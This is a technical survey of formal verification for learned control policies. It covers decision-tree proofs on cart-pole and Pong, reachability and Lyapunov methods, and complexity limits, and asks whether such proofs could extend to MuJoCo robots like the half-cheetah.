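# Scaling formal verification of learned policies from cart-pole and Pong to MuJoCo tasks

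## What it means to verify a learned policy, and how the two groups of tasks differ

In control and reinforcement learning, a policy is a function that takes the observed state of a machine and returns an action, such as how hard to push or how much torque to apply to a joint. A learned policy is one that an algorithm has fitted from trial and error or from examples, usually as a neural network. Formally verifying it means proving that the machine it controls behaves as required from every starting state in a stated set. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) places this work in a longer tradition of proofs about software, in which engineers first specify exactly what behaviour is acceptable and then prove that the program complies.

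Such proofs exist for some small control problems, including balancing a pole on a cart and playing a simplified version of the video game Pong. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) reports proofs for both. The paper also describes a policy trained for the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, but proves nothing about it. Whether such proofs can be extended to policies for tasks like the half-cheetah is still an open question.

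### The closed loop

Cart-pole is the standard small example. A cart slides along a track with a pole hinged on top, and the policy has to keep the pole upright by pushing the cart. The state consists of the cart's position x and velocity v, and the pole's angle θ and angular velocity ω. In *Cart Pole* from Gymnasium, a widely used library of reinforcement-learning tasks, the policy has two actions, pushing the cart left or right with a fixed force. Each state variable starts between −0.05 and 0.05. The episode ends in failure if the pole leans more than 12° or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, and otherwise ends after 500 steps.

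Write s(t) for the state at step t, π for the policy and f for the dynamics, the rule that gives the next state from the present state and the action. Then

s(t+1) = f(s(t), π(s(t))).

In the closed loop, the policy π reads the state and picks a push, and the dynamics f turn the state and push into a new state, which the policy reads next. A claim such as "the pole stays up" is about π and f together. The same policy might balance the pole on one cart and drop it on a heavier one, because the added mass changes f.

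### Tests, rewards and proofs

A test runs the loop from one starting state. A hundred episodes of cart-pole check a hundred points in a four-dimensional box of possible starting states. That is good evidence about typical behaviour, but it doesn't establish what happens from the other points in the box.

Average reward is an even weaker guide, because it combines all the episodes into one number. Cart-pole gives one point per step, up to 500, and Gymnasium sets the reward threshold at 475. A policy that dropped the pole almost at once in one episode out of twenty, and balanced it perfectly in the other nineteen, could still reach that threshold. Even a policy with a perfect average can still fail. One of the Pong policies that Bastani and colleagues trained got the maximum score over 50 test games, but their solver then found a starting state near the edge of the screen from which the paddle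 could miss the ball.

A proof shows that the required inequalities hold for every starting state in the box, whatever values its four numbers take. Because the box is continuous, the starting states can't be checked one by one. The proof has to handle whole regions of states at a time, and most of the field's vocabulary describes ways of doing that.

### The vocabulary, on cart-pole

The *property*, or specification, is the precise statement that the proof must establish. For cart-pole, it could be that |θ(t)| ≤ 12° and |x(t)| ≤ 2.4 for every s(0) in the box [−0.05, 0.05]⁴ and every step t from 0 to T. Changing the box, the limits or T changes the property, so calling a policy "verified" means little unless all of them are stated.

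T is the *horizon*, the number of steps that the proof covers. A proof with T = 500 would cover a full episode, and one with infinite T would show that the pole never falls. The horizon people can manage is often much shorter than the one they want. Bastani and colleagues wrote their cart-pole property with an infinite horizon but proved it only for the first ten steps, using a linear approximation of f. They scored the policy on episodes of 200 steps.

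The *reachable set* R(t) contains every state that the closed loop can be in at step t. It begins as the box of starts, R(0), and each later set is the image of the one before:

R(t+1) = { f(s, π(s)) : s in R(t) }.

The property holds if no R(t) up to the horizon contains a state with the pole beyond 12° or the cart beyond 2.4. Checking this is difficult because the sets do not stay simple. Where the policy pushes left in one part of the box and right in another, the two parts move differently and the box splits. With two actions there can be up to 2ᵗ pieces after t steps, which is 1,024 after ten steps and far too many to list after 500. A real policy will usually produce fewer, but the definition does not guarantee this.

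Verifiers therefore usually replace the exact set of reachable states with an *over-approximation*, a simpler set that contains it. Suppose that after some steps the reachable states form a thin diagonal strip in the plane of angle and angular velocity, so that whenever the pole leans right, it is swinging back to the left. The smallest axis-aligned rectangle around that strip also has a corner of unreachable states, where the pole leans right and swings further right. If the whole rectangle stays within the limits, so does the strip, and the safe verdict is sound. If the rectangle crosses 12°, the unreachable corner may be the cause, and the alarm may be false. The error can also compound, because the next step starts from the whole rectangle. Over a long horizon, the over-approximation can grow too large to prove safety, even when the policy is safe.

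A *counterexample* is a start, or a whole trajectory, that violates the property. Here, it is four numbers within ±0.05 from which the pole passes 12° before step T. One counterexample refutes the claim. A standard way to search for one is to negate the property and use a solver to look for values that make the negation true. If the solver shows that no such values exist, the property is proved. A plain search by simulation, which Manganaris and colleagues class as falsification, can find counterexamples, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exist.

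An *inductive invariant* can prove safety for any number of steps, not just up to a fixed horizon. In its simplest form, it is a set of states I that contains every starting state and that the system never leaves in one step. If I also contains no failed state, the pole never falls, by induction, so only a single step from the states in I has to be checked. Finding I is the hard part. On cart-pole, it has to tie angle and velocity together, so that a pole near the limit is in the set only if it is moving slowly or already on its way back. The set of all states with the pole within 12° and the cart within 2.4 does not work, because a pole at 11.9° that is swinging outward fast will be past the limit one step later.

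A looser form of invariance lets the system leave the set as long as it always returns, but the proof must also rule out failure while the system is outside the set. Bastani and colleagues used this form for their simplified Pong, proving that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen returns there within a fixed number of steps. They suggest that an invariant set might also free the cart-pole proof from its ten-step limit.

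### Correctness, stability and local robustness

Most properties that people prove about policies fall into three types. One is *correctness*, which means that the system never enters a failed state, as in the cart-pole property above, or that it reaches some goal, as in "the cart eventually gets to the right-hand end of the track."

A closed loop is *stable* around a goal state if the system converges to that state over time from every start in some surrounding region, called the region of attraction. For cart-pole, the natural goal is the cart at rest in the centre with the pole upright. Stability is a stronger requirement than not falling, because a pole that rocks between −5° and 5° forever satisfies the correctness property but is not stable. The neural network trained by Bastani and colleagues and the decision tree they extracted from it both scored perfectly on cart-pole, but neither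 was stable, since the reward was only for keeping the pole up. With two fixed pushes and no option of zero force, convergence to rest is impossible, because any push at the goal state moves the cart away from it. For their stability proof, Bastani and colleagues retrained the policy and let it choose from a continuous range of forces.

A policy π is *locally robust*, or ε-robust, at a single state s₀ if π(s) = π(s₀) for every state s that differs from s₀ by at most ε in each variable. On cart-pole, this might mean that a small error in the measured angle does not change the push from left to right. For continuous actions, the usual requirement is that the action changes only slightly.

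Verifying correctness or stability requires the dynamics f. Local robustness depends only on the policy π, so it can be checked even when the dynamics are unknown, which Bastani and colleagues give as their main reason for studying it. Because it ignores the dynamics, local robustness is also a much weaker property. For example, a policy that pushes left in every state is robust everywhere, for any ε, but it will let the pole fall.

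### The MuJoCo tasks

MuJoCo, short for Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact, is a physics engine for jointed bodies that touch their surroundings. MuJoCo's *Overview* says that when bodies touch, such as a foot and the ground, the engine finds the contact forces by solving a convex optimisation problem and allows the contact to be slightly soft. Contact is a large part of why these tasks are hard for a verifier, but a task isn't hard just because it runs in MuJoCo. The first of the eleven tasks in Gymnasium's *MuJoCo* collection is a cart-pole with continuous actions.

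In the MuJoCo tasks, by contrast, the policy has to control a robot with several driven joints. Gymnasium's *Hopper* is a two-dimensional, one-legged robot with three driven joints that has to hop forward. *Half Cheetah* is also two-dimensional, with a front leg, a back leg and six driven joints, and has to run as fast as it can. *Ant* moves in three dimensions on four legs with eight driven joints. *Humanoid* has a torso, two legs, two arms and 17 driven joints, and has to walk forward without falling over.

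The table gives sizes for the current version of each task (v5 for the robots). The full-state size is the number of position and velocity values that the simulator updates at each step, and the times in seconds are calculated from the documented step lengths.

| Task | Action | Observation | Full state (positions + velocities) | Failure that ends an episode | Full episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
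| Cart-pole | 1 push, left or right | 4 | 4 (2 + 2) | pole beyond 12° or cart beyond 2.4 | 500 steps |
| Hopper | 3 torques | 11 | 12 (6 + 6) | torso at or below 0.7 m, or tilted 0.2 rad or more; extreme values | 1,000 steps (8 s) |
| Half-cheetah | 6 torques | 17 | 18 (9 + 9) | none | 1,000 steps (50 s) |
| Ant | 8 torques | 105 | 29 (15 + 14) | torso outside 0.2–1.0 m; non-finite values | 1,000 steps (50 s) |
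| Humanoid | 17 torques | 348 | 47 (24 + 23) | torso outside 1.0–2.0 m | 1,000 steps (15 s) |

The observation is the policy's input, and its size can understate or overstate the size of the robot's full state. For the hopper and the half-cheetah, it is one number short of the full state because the default setting leaves out how far the robot has travelled. The hopper's velocities are also clipped at ±10, so two different fast motions can produce the same observation. For the ant and the humanoid, the observation is several times larger than the state. The ant's 105 entries include 78 for external forces on its body parts, and the humanoid's 348 include 303 for masses and inertias, body velocities and forces that the simulator computes. These extra entries add no new directions in which the robot can move, and a user can switch them off, leaving 27 entries for the ant and 45 for the humanoid.

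The number of policy inputs and the number of state dimensions matter to different parts of a proof. A local robustness check works on the policy's inputs, of which the humanoid has 348. Reachable sets and invariants are defined over the physical state, which has 47 dimensions for the same robot. Only 46 of these are independent, because MuJoCo stores the torso's orientation as four numbers where three would do. This is also why the ant and the humanoid have one more position coordinate than velocity coordinates. A claim that a method "handles 100 dimensions" could refer to either the inputs or the state.

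The closed-loop equation also applies to all these robots, except that π now acts on the observation computed from the simulation. MuJoCo's *Simulation* page describes the simulations as deterministic, and the randomness in the tasks comes from the starting state. For cart-pole, f is a few lines of algebra, but for the humanoid it is a program that detects collisions, solves for the contact forces and then integrates, several times for each action. Reproducing the simulation exactly also requires the previous step's accelerations, which the solver uses as its first guess. MuJoCo treats their effect as negligible once the solver has converged, but many physical systems amplify small differences exponentially over many steps. A bit-for-bit proof about the running code would have to account for these differences too.

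### What would count as transfer

Successfully extending verification to MuJoCo tasks would mean proving a property of the policy and dynamics together, for a useful set of starting states and over a useful horizon. For the hopper, the proof could show that the torso stays above 0.7 m and within 0.2 rad of upright for 1,000 steps from every start within ±0.005 of the standing pose in all twelve state variables. Gymnasium draws its starting states from this same box. A result for a single starting state would only be a test, and a ten-step proof would cover just 0.08 seconds, a fraction of one hop. If a simpler model replaced MuJoCo's f, the theorem would hold for that model, and extending it to the simulator would require a separate argument.

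How large a set of states and how long a horizon a proof must cover to be useful is partly a matter of judgement. The task's own starting states and episode length are a reasonable standard, but not always a complete one. The half-cheetah and the ant draw their starting velocities from a normal distribution, which is unbounded, so a proof for them needs a cut-off and a statement of what share of starts lies beyond it. A small set could also be very useful if it were an invariant that the running robot keeps returning to, since the horizon would then be unlimited.

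## Proofs for decision-tree policies on Pong and cart-pole

In 2018, Bastani and colleagues published VIPER (Verifiability via Iterative Policy Extraction), a method that trains a decision tree to imitate a neural network and then verifies the tree rather than the network.

A decision-tree policy picks its action through a series of threshold tests. Schilling, Lukina and colleagues (2023), in *Safety verification of decision-tree policies in continuous time*, give a cart-pole tree small enough to print in full, with the angle θ in radians and the angular velocity ω in radians per second:

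- if θ ≤ −0.014, push left;
- otherwise, if ω ≤ −0.201, push left;
- otherwise, push right.

This tree has five nodes (two tests and three leaves), and it ignores the cart's position and speed. Each leaf corresponds to a box in the state space, possibly unbounded on some sides, where the action is constant. A verifier can check the leaves one at a time, replacing the policy with a fixed action in each, and analyze only the dynamics. Neural networks usually divide the state space into far too many pieces for this.

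### From network to tree

Decision trees are hard to train by trial and error. One older method averaged only 104.3 points out of 200 on cart-pole after 200,000 episodes. Copying a trained network works better, but a tree that learns only from states the network visits tends to go wrong, because its small mistakes soon take it to states for which it has no examples. An existing algorithm, DAgger, deals with this by letting the tree play, recording what the network would have done in each state the tree reaches, and fitting a new tree to all the data collected so far.

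VIPER keeps this loop and adds a weight for each state:

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a).

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward that follows if the policy takes action a in state s and the network then takes over, and V(s) is the total if the network chooses every action. The weight w(s) is therefore the most reward that one wrong action in s can lose. With the pole upright and still, the policy can recover from either push, so the weight is small. With the pole at 11° and swinging outwards, the wrong push loses the reward from the rest of the episode. VIPER draws its training examples with probability proportional to w(s), so that the tree uses its tests on the states where a mistake loses a lot of reward. To get a perfect score on Atari Pong, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes and DAgger needed one with 7,967.

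Copying the network into a decision tree doesn't guarantee safety. Bastani and colleagues prove a bound on how much average reward the copy can lose, but only for a version of the algorithm that assumes a convex loss function, which decision trees don't have. The tree is a new policy, so a proof about the tree doesn't apply to the network.

The table lists what they proved for each tree.

| Task | Tree | Property | Dynamics used in the proof | Coverage | Solving time |
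|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy Pong | 31 nodes | the paddle never misses the ball | exact, piecewise linear | unlimited steps | under 5 s |
| Cart-pole | 3 nodes | the pole stays up | linear approximation | 10 steps | 1.5 s |
| Cart-pole | 3 nodes, linear leaves | the system comes to rest upright | degree-5 Taylor approximation | unlimited time, from deviations up to 0.03 | 3.9 s |
| Atari Pong | 769 nodes | the action does not change near a given state | none | 5 separate states | about 2.9 s per state |
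| Half-cheetah | 9,757 nodes | none | none | none | none |

### Toy Pong

The toy game replaces Pong's opponent with a wall. A ball bounces without friction around a screen 30 units wide and 20 units high, and the policy moves a paddle along the bottom edge or leaves it where it is. The five numbers in the state are the ball's two position coordinates, its two velocity components and the paddle's position. The ball's vertical speed is always between 1 and 2 units per step.

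This game suits a solver very well. The ball travels in straight lines, a bounce only reverses one component of its velocity, and each leaf of the tree moves the paddle in a fixed way. The state space therefore divides into regions S₁, …, Sₖ, and within region Sᵢ the next state is a fixed linear function Bᵢ of the present one. The rules for step t are then

D(t) = ⋀ᵢ [ s(t−1) ∈ Sᵢ ⇒ s(t) = Bᵢ s(t−1) ],

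where ⋀ means that the implication must hold for every region i. Write U(t) for "the ball is in the upper half of the screen at step t". At the lowest vertical speed, the ball needs at most 2 × 20 / 1 = 40 steps to come down and go back up, so the property is

U(0) ∧ D(1) ∧ … ∧ D(40) ⇒ U(1) ∨ … ∨ U(40).

A missed ball ends the game without returning to the upper half, so a guaranteed return rules out a miss. Once the ball is back in the upper half, the same argument applies again, for as long as the game lasts.

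Bastani and colleagues gave the negation of this property to Z3, an SMT solver, which decides whether any values can satisfy a logical formula. Z3 in effect searched for a 40-step game that obeys the rules and in which the ball starts in the upper half and never returns there. It found the counterexample near the edge of the screen, where the paddle moves back and forth. The original network didn't fail from that start, but the researchers had no way of knowing whether it failed from others.

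Bastani and colleagues fixed the problem in two ways. They added a test at the top of the tree that picks a safer action in the region where the tree had gone wrong. Separately, they lengthened the paddle from 8 units to 9. They ran Z3 again for each fix, and it proved that no counterexample remained. Lengthening the paddle changes the game, not the policy, so that proof is about an easier task. One of the paper's NeurIPS reviewers asked why Bastani and colleagues would prefer this to changing the policy.

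The published formula for D(t) has a misprint, joining the implications with "or" instead of "and". An implication is true whenever its premise is false, and each state lies in only one region, so with "or" the implications for the other regions would make D(t) true for any next state, and the ball could jump anywhere. Another reviewer of Bastani and colleagues noticed this, and a developer who later rebuilt their toy Pong proof confirmed by experiment that the formula has to be a conjunction. The mistake is probably only in the text, because with "or" Z3 would have reported false counterexamples every time and could not have proved anything.

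The same developer's check took about 38 seconds on a considerably larger tree. It also exposed an assumption about the paddle's speed, which the paper does not specify. The developer calculated that if the ball starts at the centre of the screen and the paddle at the middle of the bottom edge, no policy can play perfectly unless the paddle moves at least 1.5 units per step.

The paper's set of starting states is much wider than that, because it restricts only the ball's height and lets the paddle start anywhere. A ball at half height that falls at 2 units per step lands after five steps. If it lands at one edge and the paddle starts at the other, the paddle has to cover 26 units in those five steps. So the theorem can hold only if the paddle moves more than 5 units per step or its starting position is limited, and the definition of the set includes no such limit.

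### Cart-pole: ten steps without falling

For the cart-pole safety proof, the policy had to move the cart to the right while keeping the pole up. Bastani and colleagues describe this as a toy version of the property they would want for a walking robot, which should run as fast as possible and provably never fall over. A tree with one test and two leaves was enough for a perfect score.

The cart-pole proof uses a linear approximation of the dynamics, f(s, a) ≈ As + Ba, because Z3 can't easily handle the sines and cosines in the real equations. The approximation is accurate while the pole is close to upright, but the proof doesn't bound the error, so the theorem strictly applies only to the linearized system. The paper suggests enclosing the real f between piecewise-linear upper and lower bounds, which would make the result hold for the real equations too.

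The short horizon is a bigger weakness. At the usual control period of 0.02 seconds, ten steps last only 0.2 seconds. With the standard cart-pole constants, a policy that pushes the same way at every step takes about nine steps to drop a pole that starts upright, so a ten-step proof rules out little beyond policies that bad.

### Cart-pole: coming to rest

The stability proof has no such time limit. It covers the retrained policy with continuous forces, which was distilled from a linear-quadratic regulator, a classical controller with a stability guarantee for the linearised system. Each leaf of this tree holds a linear function of the state instead of a fixed push.

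The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a positive function V of the state that decreases along every trajectory until the system reaches its goal. If such a function exists on a region that trajectories can't leave, every trajectory that starts there converges to the goal. Bastani and colleagues looked for one of the form V(s) = sᵀPs, whose level sets are ellipsoids around the upright position. They first chose the matrix P so that V decreases for the linearised system. Then they looked for the largest ρ for which V also decreases everywhere in the region V(s) ≤ ρ under a more accurate model, a degree-5 Taylor polynomial.

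The condition they used for this is

λ(s) · sᵀP f(s, π(s)) + (ρ − V(s)) · ‖s‖² ≤ 0 for all s, with λ(s) ≥ 0.

At any state inside the region other than the goal, V(s) is below ρ, so the second term is positive and the first has to be negative. Since λ(s) can't be negative, sᵀP f(s, π(s)) must be negative. This is half the rate at which V changes, so V is decreasing. Everything in the condition is a polynomial, which allows the use of sum-of-squares programming. A polynomial that can be written as a sum of squares is never negative, and standard optimisation software can search for such a sum.

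The search gave ρ = 3.75, and the resulting region contains every state in which all four variables are within 0.03 of the goal. The box of starting states extends to 0.05, so the 0.03 box fills about 13% of its volume, though the full region may cover more. For comparison, after more than ten minutes, a method that checks the Lyapunov conditions point by point on a grid had verified a region with 10⁻¹⁵ of the volume.

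The paper's argument has a gap where it moves from one leaf to the whole tree. The Lyapunov function V belongs to the linear policy in the leaf that contains the goal, and Bastani and colleagues take the tree's region of attraction to be the part of the ellipsoid in this leaf. But a trajectory can cross into the other leaf, where a different policy applies, while V is still decreasing. The argument holds only if the ellipsoid lies entirely inside the leaf. Whether this affects the reported region depends on where the tree's single test puts the boundary between the leaves.

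### Atari Pong: one state at a time

For the real Atari game, the authors had no equations for the dynamics, so they could only check local robustness. The largest disturbance that the tree tolerates at a state s₀ is the distance to the nearest leaf with a different action:

ε(s₀) = min { ε : some s in a leaf with another action has |sᵢ − s₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every i }.

The paper's second misprint is "max" instead of "min" in the programme for each leaf. Maximising ε would have no finite answer, since a larger ε only loosens the constraints.

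The five-node cart-pole tree above pushes right when all state variables are zero. The two leaves that push left begin at θ = −0.014 and ω = −0.201. The action therefore stays the same for any disturbance smaller than 0.014, the distance to the nearer leaf.

The same method applies to the Atari tree, which has hundreds of leaves. Bastani and colleagues computed ε at five random states and got values from 0.5 to 2.8. They also ran Reluplex, a solver for neural networks, on a separately trained network at the same five states. It took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four of them and hit the one-hour limit on the fifth. Reluplex located ε only to within 0.1, while the tree method was accurate to 10⁻⁵. The two tools analysed different policies, and five states is a small sample, but the difference is large enough to support the claim that trees are much easier to check.

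### The half-cheetah tree and the reviewers' objections

The paper's only MuJoCo result is about training. The half-cheetah tree scored 4,014, about 4% below the 4,189 scored by the network it copied. So a tree can imitate a policy for running quite well, but this one needed more than 300 times as many nodes as the toy Pong tree. Bastani and colleagues did not verify any property of the half-cheetah tree, not even local robustness.

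Two of the three NeurIPS reviewers questioned how widely the method of Bastani and colleagues would apply. One found correctness the most compelling property, but objected that proving it requires a full model of the environment, which real applications usually lack. The other wanted more discussion of how to get the dynamics for other problems and how hard it would be, even with known dynamics, to write the constraints in the form VIPER needs. This reviewer suggested discussing how complex the properties would be on MuJoCo tasks.

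Bastani and colleagues address the point about models in a footnote to the published paper. They call it reasonable to assume known dynamics because models exist for most real robots, including sophisticated ones such as the walking robot Atlas. The paper does not discuss how complex the properties would be on MuJoCo tasks.

That second question is harder for the half-cheetah. The dynamics of a simulated robot are fully known, since they are a program anyone can run. But the closed-loop proofs needed piecewise linear dynamics for toy Pong, linear dynamics for cart-pole safety and polynomial dynamics for stability. Neither a model of Atlas nor MuJoCo's own code comes in any of these forms.

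### Richer trees and longer horizons

Later work on trees has loosened several of these restrictions, though usually one at a time.

*MoËT* (Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues, 2019) replaces VIPER's single decision tree with several small trees and a linear rule that assigns each state to one of them. An ordinary tree tests one variable at a time, so it can only approximate a diagonal boundary with a staircase. In a small grid world whose best policy switches along the diagonal, VIPER's tree grew from 9 nodes on a 5 × 5 grid to 21 on a 10 × 10 grid, while MoËT needed three nodes on every grid. In the version meant for verification, exactly one tree determines each action, so the whole policy still translates into linear inequalities. Vasic and colleagues translated a cart-pole policy this way and used Z3 to check the same safety property as in the VIPER paper. Their method therefore allows a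 better policy for the same number of nodes, but the theorem about cart-pole is much the same.

A policy for a physical machine reads the state at fixed intervals and holds its action in between, so checking only at the readings can miss a violation that starts and ends between two of them. The verifier by Schilling and colleagues encloses every state the system can reach during each interval, using polynomials with an explicit, proven error margin, so the proof applies to the actual nonlinear equations. At the end of each interval, the verifier passes the set of possible states down the tree and splits the set wherever a threshold cuts through it.

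They also found a way to prove safety for unlimited time. If every set the verifier reaches at the start of some interval lies inside sets it has already explored, the system can't reach any new states afterwards. On cart-pole, this check proved that the pole stays within 0.06 of upright forever. The paper gives this limit in degrees, but the tree and the equations use radians, which would make it about 3.4°. The check can't always succeed, because the general problem is undecidable even for trees with very simple dynamics.

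The largest system in the paper is a quadrotor drone with six state variables, controlled by a tree with 177 nodes. The verifier proved in a few minutes that the drone reaches its goal within 30 control intervals without leaving a safety corridor. Earlier work verified a neural policy for the same drone, but had to divide the starting states into 16 subsets and spend 10 to 59 minutes on each.

In the experience of Schilling and colleagues, the difficulty of a problem depends mainly on how often the reachable set straddles a threshold, because the set may split each time. Size alone did not determine which problems were hard. A preliminary attempt to verify the cart-pole task that starts with the pole hanging down failed, though the equations are the same.

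In 2024, Jain, Cascioli and colleagues used another method to verify policies over unlimited horizons in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*. Their policies are tree ensembles, in which many trees each add to a score for every action and the policy takes the action with the highest total. The verifier groups states according to a list of yes-or-no statements, such as "the robot is less than one metre from the wall", instead of following the states step by step. It then draws an arrow from one group to another if the policy can take at least one state in the first to a state in the second. If no path of arrows leads from the starting states to an unsafe group before reaching the goal, the policy is safe for any number of steps. If there is such a path but no real trajectory follows it, the verifier adds more statements and tries again.

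Each arrow requires answering a question about the policy, and most of the speedup came from answering these questions with Veritas, a solver made for tree ensembles. Veritas was at least ten times faster than Z3 and the optimiser Gurobi on all but the smallest problems. It accepts only box-shaped constraints, so extra trees represent the other constraints by subtracting a large penalty from an action's score wherever a constraint fails. The ensembles were typically orders of magnitude faster to verify than the neural networks they had learned from, and their policies were of similar quality.

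The tasks were mostly planning problems, such as stacking blocks and moving aircraft parts, along with a simple wheeled robot that must not drive into walls. In all of them, each variable's next value is either a linear function of the current state or any value in a fixed range. These proofs have no step limit, but they depend on dynamics much simpler than those of a running robot or even a cart-pole.

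### Pushing boxes through the tree

König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, returned to the standard cart-pole task and tried to prove safety for 200 steps, using the full nonlinear equations. Their verifier represents the reachable states as a set of boxes. At each step, it cuts every box along the tree's thresholds, so that each piece lies in a single leaf and gets a single action. Then it computes a new box containing every state that piece can reach.

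The five-node tree from the start of this section is an example, with approximate numbers calculated from the standard cart-pole constants. The threshold at θ = −0.014 splits the box of starting states in two, and no starting state reaches the threshold at ω = −0.201. Where the pole leans further left than the θ threshold, the tree pushes left, and after one step ω is between about 0.23 and 0.34. In the rest of the box, the tree pushes right, and after one step ω is between about −0.35 and −0.23.

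The angle has hardly changed in that time, so both new boxes still straddle −0.014 and split again, giving four boxes after two decisions. To slow this growth, the verifier drops any box that lies inside another with the same action.

The verifier can split a box exactly along a threshold, because the pieces are also boxes. The error comes from the dynamics, which turn a box into a slightly curved and tilted shape that the verifier must enclose in a new box. On cart-pole, the median excess per step was at most 0.02% of the width in each dimension. But even a small excess can push a box across a threshold, and the verifier then gives the piece on the other side an action that the real system would never take there. An "unsafe" verdict can therefore be a false alarm, but a "safe" verdict is a proof, even allowing for rounding in the computer's arithmetic.

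König and colleagues first used the verifier to compare safety with reward. They trained 21 new cart-pole trees with VIPER and 32 policies with SYMPOL, a method that trains trees directly by reinforcement learning, and picked three of each with near-maximal scores. All six passed a ten-step check like the one in the VIPER paper, but none passed for 200 steps, and one passed for only 27. Simulation found real failures before step 200 for two of the three VIPER trees, so the failed checks weren't all false alarms. One of those trees failed from 12 of 100 million sampled starting states, so a test of 1,000 episodes would almost certainly have missed the problem.

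The rest of the paper is about repairing such policies. When a box leaves the safe set, VESPA traces it back ten steps to a region where the policy could still have saved the pole, and retrains the tree with half of its episodes starting from regions like this. It then verifies the new tree and keeps it if the proof reaches at least as far as before. Control runs used the same loop with ordinary starts only, to test whether the counterexamples helped. There were 48 pairs of cart-pole runs, from 24 input policies with two random seeds each. The 24 policies were 12 trees, each in a pruned and an unpruned version that act identically.

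The average number of verified steps rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7 after retraining with counterexamples, and to at least 85.2 after retraining without them. So most of the gain came from retraining and keeping the best tree, and the counterexamples mainly made this faster. Two rounds with counterexamples achieved as much as ten without. The average score fell from 496 to 423 out of 500, perhaps because the retraining episodes stopped at step 200 while the score counts 500 steps. The starting average of 63.8 covers only trees that the verifier could declare unsafe before it ran out of memory, which excluded 13 other training seeds.

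No cart-pole policy was verified for all 200 steps. The verifier ran out of memory on a data-centre GPU in 40 of the 48 runs with counterexamples, so the final averages are only lower bounds. König and colleagues point out that they still verified about nine times as many steps as the ten that Bastani and colleagues and Vasic and colleagues had verified. That comparison leaves out the cart-pole proof by Schilling and colleagues, which has no time limit but covers only a single five-node tree and a limit on the pole's angle.

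Results were much better on the second task, mountain car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The property to prove was that the car reaches the top within 200 steps. None of the input policies did this from every start. After at most five rounds of retraining, König and colleagues had a complete proof in 53 of the 60 runs that used counterexamples and 46 of the 60 that didn't.

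Mountain car has only two state variables, position and velocity, and the car always starts at rest, so the possible starting states form a line segment. The verification splits this segment into 16,384 pieces and checks each one separately. It also uses zonotopes instead of boxes. Zonotopes are symmetric shapes that can tilt to track how position and velocity vary together.

Dividing the initial states this finely is much harder with more variables. The same number of cuts along each side of the four-dimensional cart-pole box would give about 7 × 10¹⁶ pieces. König and colleagues say two things make verification harder, the number of state variables and the size of the tree. Their cart-pole trees had four variables and at most 128 leaves, whereas the half-cheetah has 18 variables and the tree that VIPER extracted for it has 4,879 leaves.

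## Which control problems have a structure that makes proof feasible

Whether a proof succeeds depends on the problem's size, the form of its dynamics, and how the policy and the dynamics interact. Toy Pong has five state variables and cart-pole has four, yet the toy Pong proof covers a game of any length, while König and colleagues' attempts on cart-pole mostly ran out of memory before step 200.

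### One pass through a network

The simplest verification question, which leaves out the dynamics, is whether any input in a given set makes a network produce a forbidden output. The network is built from ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, and linear inequalities describe both the input set and the forbidden outputs. Local robustness at a single state is a question of this kind.

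Each ReLU is either on, passing its input through, or off. For a fixed on-off pattern across all the units, the network is a linear function, and a computer can quickly check whether that pattern allows a forbidden output. But n units have up to 2ⁿ patterns, or about 3 × 10³⁸ for 128 units. Deciding whether any pattern allows a forbidden output is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed violation quickly, but nobody knows an algorithm that always finds one, or rules one out, in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network.

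The 2017 Reluplex paper gave a proof that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-hard. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired flaws in that proof and showed that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and a single output, so making the policy shallow does not avoid the hardness.

NP-completeness describes the worst case, and verifiers avoid it by giving up exactness. Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, explains that most methods enclose each ReLU between straight lines. If a unit's input lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the upper line is at most −lu/(u − l) above the true output. For inputs between −1 and 1 the gap is 0.5, and for inputs between −0.1 and 0.1 it is 0.05. If the input can't change sign, there is no gap. Small sets of states therefore give tight bounds, and a verifier can cut a large set into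 small ones. In a closed loop, however, loose bounds on the action also loosen the bounds on the next state, which is the network's input at the following step.

### Runs without a time limit

With feedback and no limit on the number of steps, the reachability problem becomes undecidable, meaning no algorithm can give the right answer in every case. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) prove this in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* by making a network behave like a computer.

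The computer is a two-counter machine, which has a numbered list of instructions and two counters that hold non-negative whole numbers. An instruction can add one to a counter, subtract one unless the counter is at zero, jump to another line if a counter is at zero, or stop. No algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it eventually stops.

The network has three inputs, the current line p and the two counters, and its three outputs are the values after one instruction. A simplified version of the construction needs only a few ReLUs per instruction. For whole numbers, the expression

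a = ReLU(p − ℓ + 1) − 2 ReLU(p − ℓ) + ReLU(p − ℓ − 1)

equals 1 if the machine is on line ℓ and 0 otherwise. If line ℓ adds one to a counter c, the new value is c + a. If it subtracts one, the new value is ReLU(c − a). For a jump, ReLU(a − c) equals 1 only if line ℓ is current and the counter is at zero, so the network can use it to change p.

The dynamics only turn the network's output into the next state. The closed loop therefore simulates the machine, and it reaches the set "p is the last line" exactly when the machine stops. No verifier can always decide whether the loop reaches this set, because it could then also decide whether the machine stops, which is impossible. The result holds for networks with six hidden layers and whole-number weights, with the loop starting from a single state. Schilling and colleagues prove the same for decision trees, whose threshold tests can identify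 the line number and check whether a counter is zero.

This problem can arise with only three state variables. Schilling and Zimmermann also cite an older result in which smooth formulas in one or two variables simulate a universal computer without a controller.

Proofs about particular policies are possible even though undecidability rules out a method that works on every policy. For example, toy Pong and cart-pole both have proofs that hold for unlimited time.

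Bounding the horizon makes safety decidable, at least for piecewise-linear systems. Running a two-counter machine for 1,000 instructions shows whether it stops within that limit. Checking a whole set of starting states takes more work, but a ReLU network turns a region with flat sides into finitely many such regions, and so do piecewise-linear dynamics. After any fixed number of steps, there are therefore finitely many regions to compare with the unsafe set. Repeating the check with one more step each time will eventually expose any unsafe policy, but the search never ends if the policy is safe.

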